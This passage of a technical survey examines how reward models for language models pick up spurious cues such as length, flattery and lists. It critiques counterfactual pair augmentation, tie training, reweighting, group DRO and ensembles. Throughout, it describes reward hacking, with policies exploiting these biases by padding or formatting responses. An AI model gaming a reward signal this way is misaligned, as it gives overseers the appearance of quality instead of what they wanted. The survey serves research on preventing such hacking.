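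Subsets of a single dataset are more promising, because the instructions are the same throughout. A developer could group the pairs by which models wrote the responses, if the dataset records this, or by the annotator's country. But Ye and colleagues point out that such methods usually rely on annotations of the unwanted features, which are hard to get for preference data.

Invariant risk minimization also can't remove a preference that all annotators share. If people in every environment prefer longer responses by the same amount, length has the same relationship to the label everywhere, and the method will keep it as a predictor. The method could still help when the strength of the confounding varies between environments, for example because one model wrote many of the responses in one subset and few in another.

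Developers can create suitable environments themselves by changing the cue in some responses, so that its link to the label varies while the questions and annotators stay the same. But this requires writing the missing versions of the responses, which these methods were meant to avoid.

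## Writing counterfactual training pairs

Developers can also write the responses that a preference dataset lacks and train on them. In the earlier example of perfectly correlated quality and length, the labels showed only that β_S + 2β_A = 3, where β_S is the weight of quality in the annotators' choices and β_A is the weight of length. Suppose a developer pads one of two equally good responses until it leads by 2 in length, and labels the pair a tie. A tie counts as half a win for each response, so

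tie loss = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the difference between the two rewards, here 2β_A. The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. The best fit is now β_A = 0 and β_S = 3, because those values fit the original pairs as well as any others do and also make the padded pair a tie.

The new pair fills the gap in the data, but the fitted value of β_A depends on how the pair is labeled. If annotators had judged the padded pair and chosen the longer response 88% of the time, the best fit would have been β_A = 1. Most methods of this kind label the new pairs by rule instead of asking annotators, so the labels reflect what the developers want from the reward and give no evidence of what annotators like.

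### From an original pair to a new one

The procedure usually has six steps:

1. Choose what to vary: the cue, the content or the prompt.
2. Generate the new response, usually by having a language model rewrite an old one.
3. Filter out failed rewrites, and often also pairs that the current reward model already gets right.
4. Label each new pair as a win, a loss or a tie.
5. Mix the new pairs with the original ones.
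6. Retrain the reward model on the mixture.

The filter matters because a failed rewrite leaves a wrong label in the training data. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a careful version. One language model rewrites a response so that it should get the opposite verdict on some criterion, and a different model judges the pair twice, once in each order. If the pair fails, the first model tries again, and the researchers give up on the example after a fixed number of attempts.

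To compare the designs, suppose the prompt is "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" Annotators chose response A, a 120-word bulleted list of five benefits, over response B, a 50-word paragraph that covers three.

| Design | New pair | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow responses from other prompts | A or B against instructions for restarting a router | A or B wins |
| | Router instructions against an answer about Australia's capital | Tie |
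| Change the content | A against A with a false claim about blood pressure | A wins |
| | B with a missing explanation added against B | The fuller version wins |
| Change the content, then the prompt | A against A with the false claim, under a question about routers | Tie |
| Change the content at a fixed length | A against an equally long but vaguer version | A wins |
| Change the length at fixed content | A cut to 50 words against B | B wins, if the reward model now prefers it |
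| Add the cue to the loser | A against B with flattery added | A wins |
| Use the edit only as a test | A without its bullets against B | None, but the original pair may count for less |
| Change only the cue | A against A without its bullets | Tie |

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Liu and colleagues create new pairs without writing new responses. They shuffle the dataset twice, which gives each prompt four responses borrowed from other prompts in addition to its own two. They label each of the prompt's own responses as better than any borrowed one, even if annotators had rejected it, because they assume it is still an acceptable answer. Any two borrowed responses are labeled a tie. Each original pair therefore yields eight new pairs with a winner and six ties.

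This weakens the link between length and being chosen because a prompt's own response is longer than a borrowed one only about half the time. The filter weakens it further. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model on the 700,000 original pairs, then used it to score a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. These errors plausibly include pairs where a long, irrelevant response outscored a short, relevant one. The chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the final 2.4 million examples, chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

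The resulting robust reward model, RRM, raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat pairs but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses per prompt. They trained policies on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without computing rewards during training. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval.

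| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

The 19-point gain in the length-controlled win rate exaggerates the improvement, because the raw win rate rose by only about 2 points. Still, the responses were 29% shorter and won slightly more often with a judge that tends to favor length, which is a good result. The ties contributed almost nothing, even though they are the only new pairs that directly train the reward model to give no credit for length.

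A borrowed response is a crude counterfactual. The router instructions differ from the exercise answer in topic, tone and vocabulary as well as length, so the pair mostly teaches the reward model to prefer relevant responses. The method also can't target cues that depend on the prompt. "You are right that Sydney is the capital" is sycophantic in reply to a question about Australia but merely irrelevant in reply to the exercise question. Liu and colleagues define artifacts, their term for the cues they want to remove, as features of the response alone, which excludes most sycophancy.

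"RRM: Robust Reward Model Training Mitigates Reward Hacking" tested whether reward models favor a stock phrase. It added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then inserted the phrase at random into new responses. Best-of-N selection favored responses with the phrase more when it used the ordinary reward model than when it used the robust reward model (RRM).

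### Does this remove the arrow from artifact to label?

Liu and colleagues also claim to prove that training on the combined data leaves no causal arrow from the artifact to the preference label. The proof is by contradiction. If the arrow existed, the label would depend on the artifact even when quality is fixed, which they say the new pairs rule out.

This is wrong as a claim about annotators. The arrow describes how people chose between the original responses, and adding rows to the dataset can't change those choices. Length doesn't influence the labels in the new rows because Liu and colleagues wrote a labeling rule that ignores it. The 700,000 original labels remain in the training data, along with whatever effect length had on them.

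The claim doesn't follow for the reward model either, because it can fit both sets of labels and keep its bias. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model could score every irrelevant response −5, short relevant ones 0 and long relevant ones 0.4. It would match the annotators on the original pairs, score any two borrowed responses equally and prefer a relevant response to a borrowed one with at least 99% probability. Policies almost always write relevant responses, so optimization could still exploit the bias.

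One of the two independence conditions in the proof is also trivially true. It requires the label to be independent of the artifact given both texts. The texts determine their own lengths, so for length this holds no matter how much annotators prefer longer responses.

In practice, the policies became less wordy, so the reward model apparently didn't learn the solution that preserves the bias. It may be easier for a neural network to reduce its reliance on length everywhere than to learn separate rules for relevant and irrelevant text. This empirical result is useful, but the causal graph doesn't guarantee it, and the method doesn't show whether the annotators were biased.

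### Recovering the prompt from the response

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* also tries to make the reward depend more on the prompt, but without creating new preference pairs. The researchers train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. Each prompt in the decoder's training data has four responses, so features that vary among them, such as wordiness, should cancel out and leave what the prompt asked for. If the decoder's error is s, the loss for a preference pair becomes

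−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + k(s_chosen − s_rejected)).

In theory, this gives each response its ordinary reward minus k · s. An answer to the exercise question loses reward if the decoder can't infer from it that the user asked about exercise.

In 87.7% of 300 test cases, the decoder had a lower error on the original response than on a longer or more flattering rewrite. It couldn't distinguish chosen from rejected responses, which suggests that it measures something other than annotators' preferences. In a reward model with 9 billion parameters, the method raised weighted accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%, compared with 85.93% for the RRM augmentation on the same data. With 2 billion parameters, it raised accuracy from 72.46% to 74.54%, but the RRM augmentation reached 75.51%.

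The researchers also compared lengthened responses with shortened versions of them. The ordinary reward model scored 24.6% on this test and the new one 48.0%, where 50% means indifference to length. The benefit to users was much smaller. In best-of-8 selection, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%.

Relevance is only part of quality. A false statement about exercise is still about exercise, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may reward errors that stay on topic. Refusing a harmful request can look irrelevant, so they switch the correction off for the most extreme 7% of training pairs. Accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% in the larger model. Repeating the question would probably also make a response easy to decode, which could encourage a new kind of padding.

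### Changing the content

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the reward, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute. Crome labels the better version as preferred. Developers don't have to name any unwanted cue, but they do have to trust the language model's list of attributes.

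These edits can reintroduce the correlation between length and quality. Adding an explanation to response B makes it better but also longer, so the new pair is another example of the longer response winning. To counter this, Crome also places the same two versions under an unrelated question, where the explanation is useless, and labels them a tie, so the reward model should learn not to reward the extra length.

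Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and kept a new pair only if an ordinary reward model was wrong or unsure about it. They generated the pairs with Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiment and with the open model Gemma 3 27B in another. They evaluated on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which changes inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text.

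| Reward model | RewardBench, Gemini pairs | RewardBench, Gemma pairs | reWordBench, Gemma pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.22% | 80.61% | 59.97% |
| RRM | 82.54% | 82.53% | 64.68% |
| Crome | 87.84% | 85.15% | 67.90% |

Only Crome uses pairs written by Gemini or Gemma, so the other two rows differ little between the experiments. With Gemma, which Srivastava and colleagues describe as the weaker writer, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining lead as a sign that Crome's strength may come from its causal design and not just from the writer's knowledge. But the drop suggests that this knowledge matters a good deal. A pair that contrasts a true claim with a false one teaches the reward model facts, which would raise its accuracy even if it had no bias to correct.

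Crome is more robust mainly because it is more accurate to begin with. Between RewardBench and reWordBench, the ordinary reward model loses 26% of its accuracy, RRM loses 22% and Crome loses 20%. By this measure, RRM already had most of Crome's improvement in robustness.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, training on such edits recovers the true weights of the quality attributes, with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of unwanted cues. The theorem assumes that changing quality never changes a cue. Adding an explanation to B violates this assumption, and they allow for such effects in their discussion.

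Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, avoid the problem by keeping length approximately fixed. They sort responses into five length bins and have GPT-4o-mini remove details or substitute wrong information without moving the response to another bin. They then label the original as better than the edited version. Length hardly helps predict which response is preferred, and the label is fairly reliable because the edit deliberately made one response worse.

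### Changing the length

Kim and colleagues also make the opposite edit, changing a response's length while trying to preserve its meaning. They took 50,000 pairs in which the annotators had preferred the longer response and used GPT-4o-mini to add or remove filler and repetition. They then used a classifier to check whether the meaning had survived, and over 98% of the edited pairs passed. This high rate may mean that the edits preserved meaning well, or that the classifier missed changes in meaning.

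Kim and colleagues then scored the pairs with a reward model and looked for reversals, such as when the model scores A above B, but scores B higher once A is as short as B. They call the original pair length-biased if more than half of its edited versions reverse the preference, which happened in 47.43% of the pairs. This figure doesn't describe preference data in general, because they had selected pairs in which the longer response was preferred. For each reversal, they added the edited pair to the training data with the label reversed, so in this example B is preferred to the shortened A.

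That label comes from the reward model they are trying to correct. They assume that when two responses are equally long, any remaining preference reflects the quality of the content. But a reward model can also score B higher for its tone or its lack of bullets. And A may have deserved to win because it covered five benefits to B's three. If cutting A to 50 words removed two of those benefits, the preference reversed because A lost content, and the method wrongly attributes the reversal to length bias.

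The final training set had 412,286 pairs. The table compares the baseline reward model with the same model after retraining, and with Kim and colleagues' own version of ODIN. The second column covers Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response, and the last two columns give the win rates of the trained policies.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy when the shorter response won | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
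|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.6% | 24.9% | 18.97% | 28.45% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 12.19% | 11.34% |
| Retrained | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.18% | 32.55% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the method reduces length bias without harming general performance. But all three reward models score about 50% on RewardBench, the same as guessing, so they had little general performance to lose. The rise from 24.9% to 49.3% shows that the reward model stopped favoring length, but 49.3% is still no better than chance on those pairs.

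The policy results are more encouraging, because the policy trained on the new rewards wrote responses 45% shorter and still had a higher raw win rate. Training against deliberately degraded answers may have helped more than reversing labels did, since the labels on pairs with degraded answers are more reliable.

### Putting the cue in the losing response

The training method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* starts with pairs in which neither response shows the cue. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to add the cue, and the chosen response is still labeled as preferred. With the exercise prompt, B might now open with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and still be labeled as rejected. The researchers combined these new pairs with some ordinary Arena pairs and continued training existing reward models on them.

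On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of controlled pairs, down from 39.4%, while RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell for three cues, by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose for two, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

The method can overcorrect because the new pairs never show the cue in a winning response, so they teach a penalty for the cue instead of indifference to it. The effect depends heavily on how many new pairs are added. Suppose the original data have 1,000 pairs in which only one response has a list, and the response with the list wins 655 of them, as in the training sample described earlier. Adding 310 pairs in which the list loses brings its win rate down to 50%, and adding 1,000 brings it down to 33%. For lists, even 50% would have been too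 low, because people preferred the version with the list about as often as the reward models did.

### Using edits to reweight the original pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edited responses without labeling them. Simple rules remove formatting, filler or stock phrases from the chosen response, and the current reward model scores the edited version against the rejected response. If the chosen response's lead changes a lot, the original pair gets less weight in training:

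weight = max(0.1, 1 − average change in lead − penalty for reversals).

Suppose A leads B by 0.8 with its bullets and by 0.3 without them. The lead shrinks by 0.5, so the pair counts half as much as usual.

They trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the more elaborate response is the worse one, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger. Accuracy on the Easy pairs hardly changed. Both models still do far better when the elaborate response is the right choice, with gaps of 41 and 36 points.

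The timing of the test matters. When the researchers calculated the weights once, before training, accuracy on the Hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below that of the ordinary reward model. An untrained reward model hasn't learned which cues to rely on, so its responses to the edits poorly predict which pairs will cause problems.

DynaCF avoids wrong labels by reweighting existing pairs, but it can't supply combinations that the data lack, which is the main advantage of writing new pairs. If every complete answer in a dataset is long, giving some of them less weight doesn't show the reward model a complete short one. Reweighting can also reduce the influence of good evidence, such as a pair in which bullets made the answer easier to follow.

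### Training on ties

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, provide a theory of why ties help. They study DPO with a log-linear policy, which in effect makes the reward a weighted sum of features. Some features, called core features, determine the preference, and the others are spurious. Spurious features gain weight in two ways:

- Mean bias: chosen responses have more of the feature on average. If they are longer, the very first training step already raises the weight on length.
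- Leakage: the feature is correlated with a core feature and picks up some of its credit.

Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, add that this happens even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. That can't be true in every case. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula and care only about quality, and the reward model can measure quality exactly, the best fit gives length no weight unless length and quality are perfectly correlated. In practice, reward models measure quality imperfectly. One that can't detect whether an answer is correct will give length some weight if longer answers are correct more often, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

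The difference between the two routes matters when balancing data. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which concerns synthetic pairs for updating a language model's knowledge, notes that removing the average difference in style does not remove leakage. For example, winners could be longer when they are much better and shorter when only slightly better. The average difference in length could then be zero, but length would still carry information about quality.

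Tie training adds pairs with the same core features and different spurious ones, and picks the winner at random. Such a pair has no average bias, and it has no difference in quality for the cue to be correlated with. It therefore pushes only on the spurious weights. For a single tie, the size of the push is proportional to

tanh(|m|/2) · |d|,

where m is the difference in reward that the model currently gives the two responses and d is their difference in the cue. A reward difference of 2 produces a push about eight times as strong as a difference of 0.2 does, and a tie that the model already scores equally has no effect.

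Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to choose ties. Their simplest rule is to take the ties with the largest reward differences, which requires only scoring them. They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter language model, trained on data in which a cue went with the better response and tested on data in which it went with the worse one. In one task, the model chose between hotels, and the cue was irrelevant details such as the building's age. In the other, the safer of two responses was always better, and the cue was the number of emojis. On the hotel task, accuracy was 92.1% after training with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

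These are strong results for so few examples, but the researchers built both tasks so that they could change the cue without affecting quality. The results don't show how to construct reliable ties for natural text. As a commenter on the tie training post acknowledges, ties from careful but imperfect raters can reduce reliance on cues that fool hasty raters, but can't train a reward model to a higher standard than the careful raters' own.

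### When the rewrite or the label is wrong

A rewrite can change more than intended, as the typo corrections that motivated RATE showed. Srivastava and colleagues tested ties between an answer and its paraphrase, and warn that the paraphrase may alter the content. Ties that pair both responses with an unrelated question avoid this problem, because neither response is useful for that question, whatever the rewrite changed. These ties gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content worked best, although Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the match is imperfect.

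Training on rewritten responses also carries a risk that doesn't arise in measurement, because the reward model can learn to use the rewriter's style as a cue. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o's rewrite is always the rejected response. The degraded answers that Kim and colleagues added, which make up about half of their training set, are also always rejected. A reward model could lower its loss on these pairs by penalizing the rewriter's habits. Crome is less exposed to this because its rewritten responses are preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. Rewriting both responses in a pair, as RATE does, would remove most of the cue.

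Even with a perfect rewrite, a tie label assumes that the cue has no legitimate value. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects evidence that the cues reward models rely on typically carry some signal about quality, and a tie label trains the reward model to ignore that signal. The assumption is more plausible for irrelevant responses than for relevant ones. Labeling two router answers a tie under the exercise question implies nothing about how long a good answer about exercise should be, but labeling A and its plain-text version a tie assumes that the bullets don't help any reader.

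A tie label can also overvalue the cue. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the longer of two similar answers only 33.7% of the time, so a tie would value the extra length more than they did.

Developers could instead have annotators judge a sample of the new pairs and use the share p who prefer the version with the cue as the label. The loss is then

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ),

which is lowest at Δ = log(p / (1 − p)). A tie is the special case p = 0.5. For the extra length, p = 0.337 gives a penalty of 0.68. For tables, which won 54% of otherwise equal comparisons among Arena users with average tastes, it gives a bonus of 0.16. This works for cues on which developers are willing to defer to annotators. For flattery they may not be, and would then have to choose p themselves.

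## Comparing causal methods with ordinary robustness methods

A simpler account of reward model biases needs no causal graph. Neural networks tend to learn shortcuts, which are easily detected features that predict the labels well enough during training. Ye and colleagues describe length bias and sycophancy in these terms. A reward model that relies on a shortcut does well on test data that resemble its training data, but fails when the shortcut no longer predicts the preferred response. On this account, it hardly matters whether a strong model, the annotators' taste or a filter linked length to the labels, and developers should prepare the reward model for a change in the data by training it for the worst case, averaging out its errors or reweighting the training examples.

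### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, divides the training data into groups and looks for the reward model that minimizes

max over groups g of (average loss on g).

If a new dataset mixes the same groups in different proportions, its average loss can't exceed the loss on the worst group, so the method protects against any change in the proportions.

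For length bias, one group could contain the pairs that the longer response won, and the other the pairs that the shorter response won. In the earlier example, the longer response wins eight pairs out of ten, and the reward model scores it d higher than the shorter one. Ordinary training sets d to 1.39, which gives a loss of 0.22 on the first group and 1.61 on the second. Group DRO sets d to 0, which gives a loss of 0.69 on both groups, regardless of why the longer responses won.

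Developers have to know which group each pair belongs to. That is easy for length, since a program can count words, but for sycophancy someone first has to judge every response.

Causal methods can also improve accuracy on the worst group. Veitch and colleagues tested their penalties on MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence contradicts another. Sentences with words such as "not" are much more likely to be labeled "contradiction". Annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the text and the conditional penalty is the right one. That penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model was least accurate, and slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty didn't improve on ordinary training.

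### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking their mean. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far this prevents reward hacking. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, and models of the same size differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which produced 25 reward models per task and size.

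The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out labels, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Preference data evidently leave much of a reward model's behavior undetermined, and some of that behavior depends on the random seed.

Ensembles of five reward models worked better than single models, especially when each member came from a different pretraining run. In a summarization task, best-of-N selection beat the starting model 85.3% of the time with the average single reward model. An ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members came from five different runs raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of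 their errors. A language model not trained on those data also rated the ensembles higher, but it detected more reward hacking after RLHF.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between members. Suppose member m gives a response the reward

r_m = r* + b + e_m,

where r* is the true reward, b is an error that all members share and e_m is an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. With five members, the standard deviation of the averaged independent error falls to 0.22, but b stays the same. If b is a bonus of 0.4 for a longer response, a thousand members would still give that bonus. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for policies: as the ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that is optimal for the members' biased average. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't help either, because the members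 agree.

Eisenstein and colleagues found five such shared errors. After RLHF with an ensemble, an assistant used lists in about half of its responses. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the source. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes mistakes easy to avoid.

Weight averaging combines several fine-tuned reward models into one by averaging their parameters, so scoring takes less compute than with an ensemble and no more than with a single reward model. If the models' parameters are close together, the combined model's score is approximately the mean of their scores. The models usually have to start from the same pretrained network for this to work, which rules out the more diverse ensembles made from separately pretrained models. Like an ensemble, weight averaging doesn't remove an error that all the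 models share.

### Reweighting preference pairs

The other approach keeps one reward model and changes how much each training pair counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, calculated weights for 74,508 preference pairs. They sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model, all close to the original and still a good fit to the training data. For each copy they recorded the loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs of RM-Bench. If the copies that do better on a certain training pair also tend to do better on the Hard pairs, then giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on Hard. The measure of this, which they call a susceptibility, is

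−Cov(loss on the benchmark split, loss on the pair − average training loss).

They then solved for the smallest change in the training pairs' weights that would raise the loss on Easy pairs, where the more elaborate response is better, and lower it on Hard pairs, where it is worse. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They trained a new reward model with 9 billion parameters on the reweighted data. A second version set separate targets for chat, code, math and two kinds of safety prompt.

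| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| One target for all domains | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Separate target for each domain | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With one target, the gain of 14.2 points on Hard almost equals the loss on Easy. The reward model relied less on style but did not become better at judging content, since accuracy fell slightly on Normal pairs, where the styles match. RM-Bench also supplied the targets, so it is not an independent test. RewardBench 2 is more independent, although the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell in both versions.

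The weights worked almost as well for other sizes of the same model family. Without recalculation, they raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for a model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points for one with 27 billion. The gain was only 2.8 points for Llama, a model from another family, so the bias probably depends on both the data and how a given kind of model learns from them. The method also requires a lot of computation, as calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

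### What the causal account adds

The causal account makes four predictions that the shortcut account doesn't make, or makes less clearly:

- The right correction depends on how the cue became linked to the label.
- More data of the same kind do not remove a bias caused by confounding.
- Removing a cue through which a response gains quality lowers accuracy.
- Reward models trained on the same confounded data share the resulting error.

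The prediction that the right correction depends on the causal structure has the best support. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on product reviews in which sentiment and the label matched only 30% of the time, then tested them on reviews where they matched more often. When the label was readers' votes on helpfulness, an ordinary classifier did worse than chance once the match reached 80%. The penalty that fitted the causal structure gave the most robust accuracy for both helpfulness and product category, although it slightly lowered accuracy on reviews like those in training. The shortcut account gives no reason to prefer one penalty to the other.

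The same point applies to group DRO. In the dataset of lenient and strict annotators, the annotators together approve every long response but only the good short ones. A reward model that gives 1 to approved responses and 0 to the others fits all the labels, so it has no loss in any group and group DRO has nothing to correct. The dataset contains no rejected long responses, which is the group that would reveal the bias. The marginal penalty detects the problem because the average reward is 1 for long responses and 0.5 for short ones.

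The review experiments used a small language model, and the researchers set the strength of the correlations. For reward models, the closest evidence is the test with the planted phrase "Yes, you are right", in which the conditional penalty did much better than the marginal one.

The shortcut account is less definite about whether more data helps, since a network with enough data might eventually learn the harder feature. That can't happen if the cue and the label are perfectly correlated. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a set of 2,066 bird images in which every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land. Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Reweighting can't help, because the set has no images of waterbirds over land or landbirds over water.

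They then showed the network 64 birds, each against both backgrounds, and used the difference to find the direction in its activations that represents the background. Penalizing the classifier for relying on that direction raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%. These counterfactual pairs supplied the missing information and didn't need labels for the type of bird.

Perfect correlation makes this an extreme case. The earlier overlap experiments suggest that even a modest number of exceptions helps when the correlation is weaker, as it is in most preference data. A more direct test would be to enlarge a preference dataset while keeping the same mix of writers and annotators, and measure how much the reward rises when a response is padded. If confounding is the cause, the effect of padding should level off above zero as the dataset grows.

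**Cues that carry quality.** When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted with a single target, accuracy on prompts that look dangerous but deserve an answer fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy pairs and from 92.2% to 75.4% on the Normal pairs. The reward model may have done worse on the Easy pairs simply because it stopped using length as a shortcut. That can't explain the drop on the Normal pairs, because the two responses in each of those pairs have the same style.

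They traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which annotators chose a full answer over a much shorter refusal. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the label of more than a quarter of them. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the loss on Easy from 44.1 points to 13.3 and the loss on Normal from 16.8 to 4.5, while preserving the gain on Hard.

Answering the question makes a response both longer and more useful, so in these pairs it is a common cause of length and usefulness, and length is not strictly a mediator. Even so, a uniform correction for length also removes evidence of quality, as Bu and colleagues concluded from prompts that need long answers. A cruder scheme that set the weights by length alone did far worse. It left accuracy on Hard above accuracy on Easy and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more.

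Ensembles do share errors, as this prediction requires, but confounding may not be the reason. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, so lists had no overall correlation with the label for a confounder to explain. Yet half of the policy's responses became lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the policy far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The shortcut account explains this at least as well as confounding does.

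Researchers could separate the explanations by training some ensemble members on data in which the stronger model writes the longer answers and others on data in which it writes the shorter ones. Under the causal account, errors from confounding would then point in opposite directions and partly cancel, while errors from how networks extrapolate would remain.

### When an invariant reward remains the best one

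Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues connects counterfactual invariance to performance on new data, but only for shifts between "causally compatible" distributions. These have the same causal graph and overall frequency of each label, and differ only in the distribution of the confounder or the rule that selects examples. For example, books might be rare among the training reviews and common later, but readers must judge a given review in the same way.

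Under such a shift, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor on the new data. The theorem requires one of three conditions:

- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The text causes the label, there is confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the effects of the core and the confounder on the label add up.

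The core is the part of the text that the cue doesn't affect. The additive condition says that

label = g(core) + h(confounder) + noise.

If lenient annotators give every response one extra point, a change in their share affects all responses equally, and the best way to score the core stays the same.

Suppose instead that experts like technical responses and dislike plain ones, and novices the opposite. Let q be +1 for a technical response and −1 for a plain one, and let the label be +q for experts and −q for novices. If experts also ask for longer responses, expertise confounds length with the label. With 80% experts, the average label is 0.6q, so the best invariant score is higher for technical responses. With 20% experts, the average is −0.6q, and the best invariant score is higher for plain ones. If half of all responses are technical, half of the labels are positive in both cases, so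 the label frequency doesn't reveal the change. An invariant reward model trained on the first population would rank responses backwards for the second.

This kind of interaction is common in preference data, where people disagree about tables and emoji as well as technical detail. Even when tastes are additive in the Bradley-Terry formula, their effects on the choices are not. A response with a lead of 1 in quality wins 73% of the time if annotators care about nothing else. If a taste for its length adds 2 to that lead for half of the annotators and subtracts 2 for the other half, it wins only 61% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.45. The higher-quality response still wins more often, but its lead is smaller, which affects how far training moves a policy.

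The theorem also compares invariant predictors only with one another. Distributionally robust optimization seeks the predictor with the lowest possible loss in the worst compatible distribution. Veitch and colleagues show in Theorem 4.4 that the best invariant predictor achieves this if the conditions above hold, the association is purely spurious and each value of the cue occurs with more than one label. Otherwise, the invariant predictor may discard information that would help in every distribution.

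### Is policy optimization such a shift?

Training a policy against a reward model is not a compatible shift. The definition lets the link between cue and label change, but optimization changes the responses, including the core. If the policy improves, annotators approve more of its responses, so the label frequencies change too. The new responses also depend on the reward model's mistakes, because the policy moves toward whatever the reward model overrates. Best-of-N selection has the same problem even though the policy stays fixed, because it chooses responses by their scores.

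Eisenstein and colleagues observed that as RLHF proceeded, their reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Exact counterfactual invariance to length would still help without a theorem about shifts, because no policy could then raise its reward through length alone. But the available penalties don't guarantee exact invariance even on the training data, and they don't constrain scores on responses unlike any in the dataset.

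Ordinary robustness methods have no better guarantee here. Group DRO covers new mixtures of the training groups, but a policy that puts lists in half of its responses may write lists that fall outside those groups. Ensembles reveal uncertainty only where their members disagree.

### What a network learns first

The shortcut account explains some findings that a causal graph does not. Singhal and colleagues tried to remove length bias by balancing the preference data. For each length difference, such as 20 tokens, they dropped pairs until the chosen response was longer by that amount as often as it was shorter. After balancing, length alone hardly predicts which response was chosen. They also tried two other changes to the training data. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

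| Training data | WebGPT | Technical answers | Synthetic dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence examples only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
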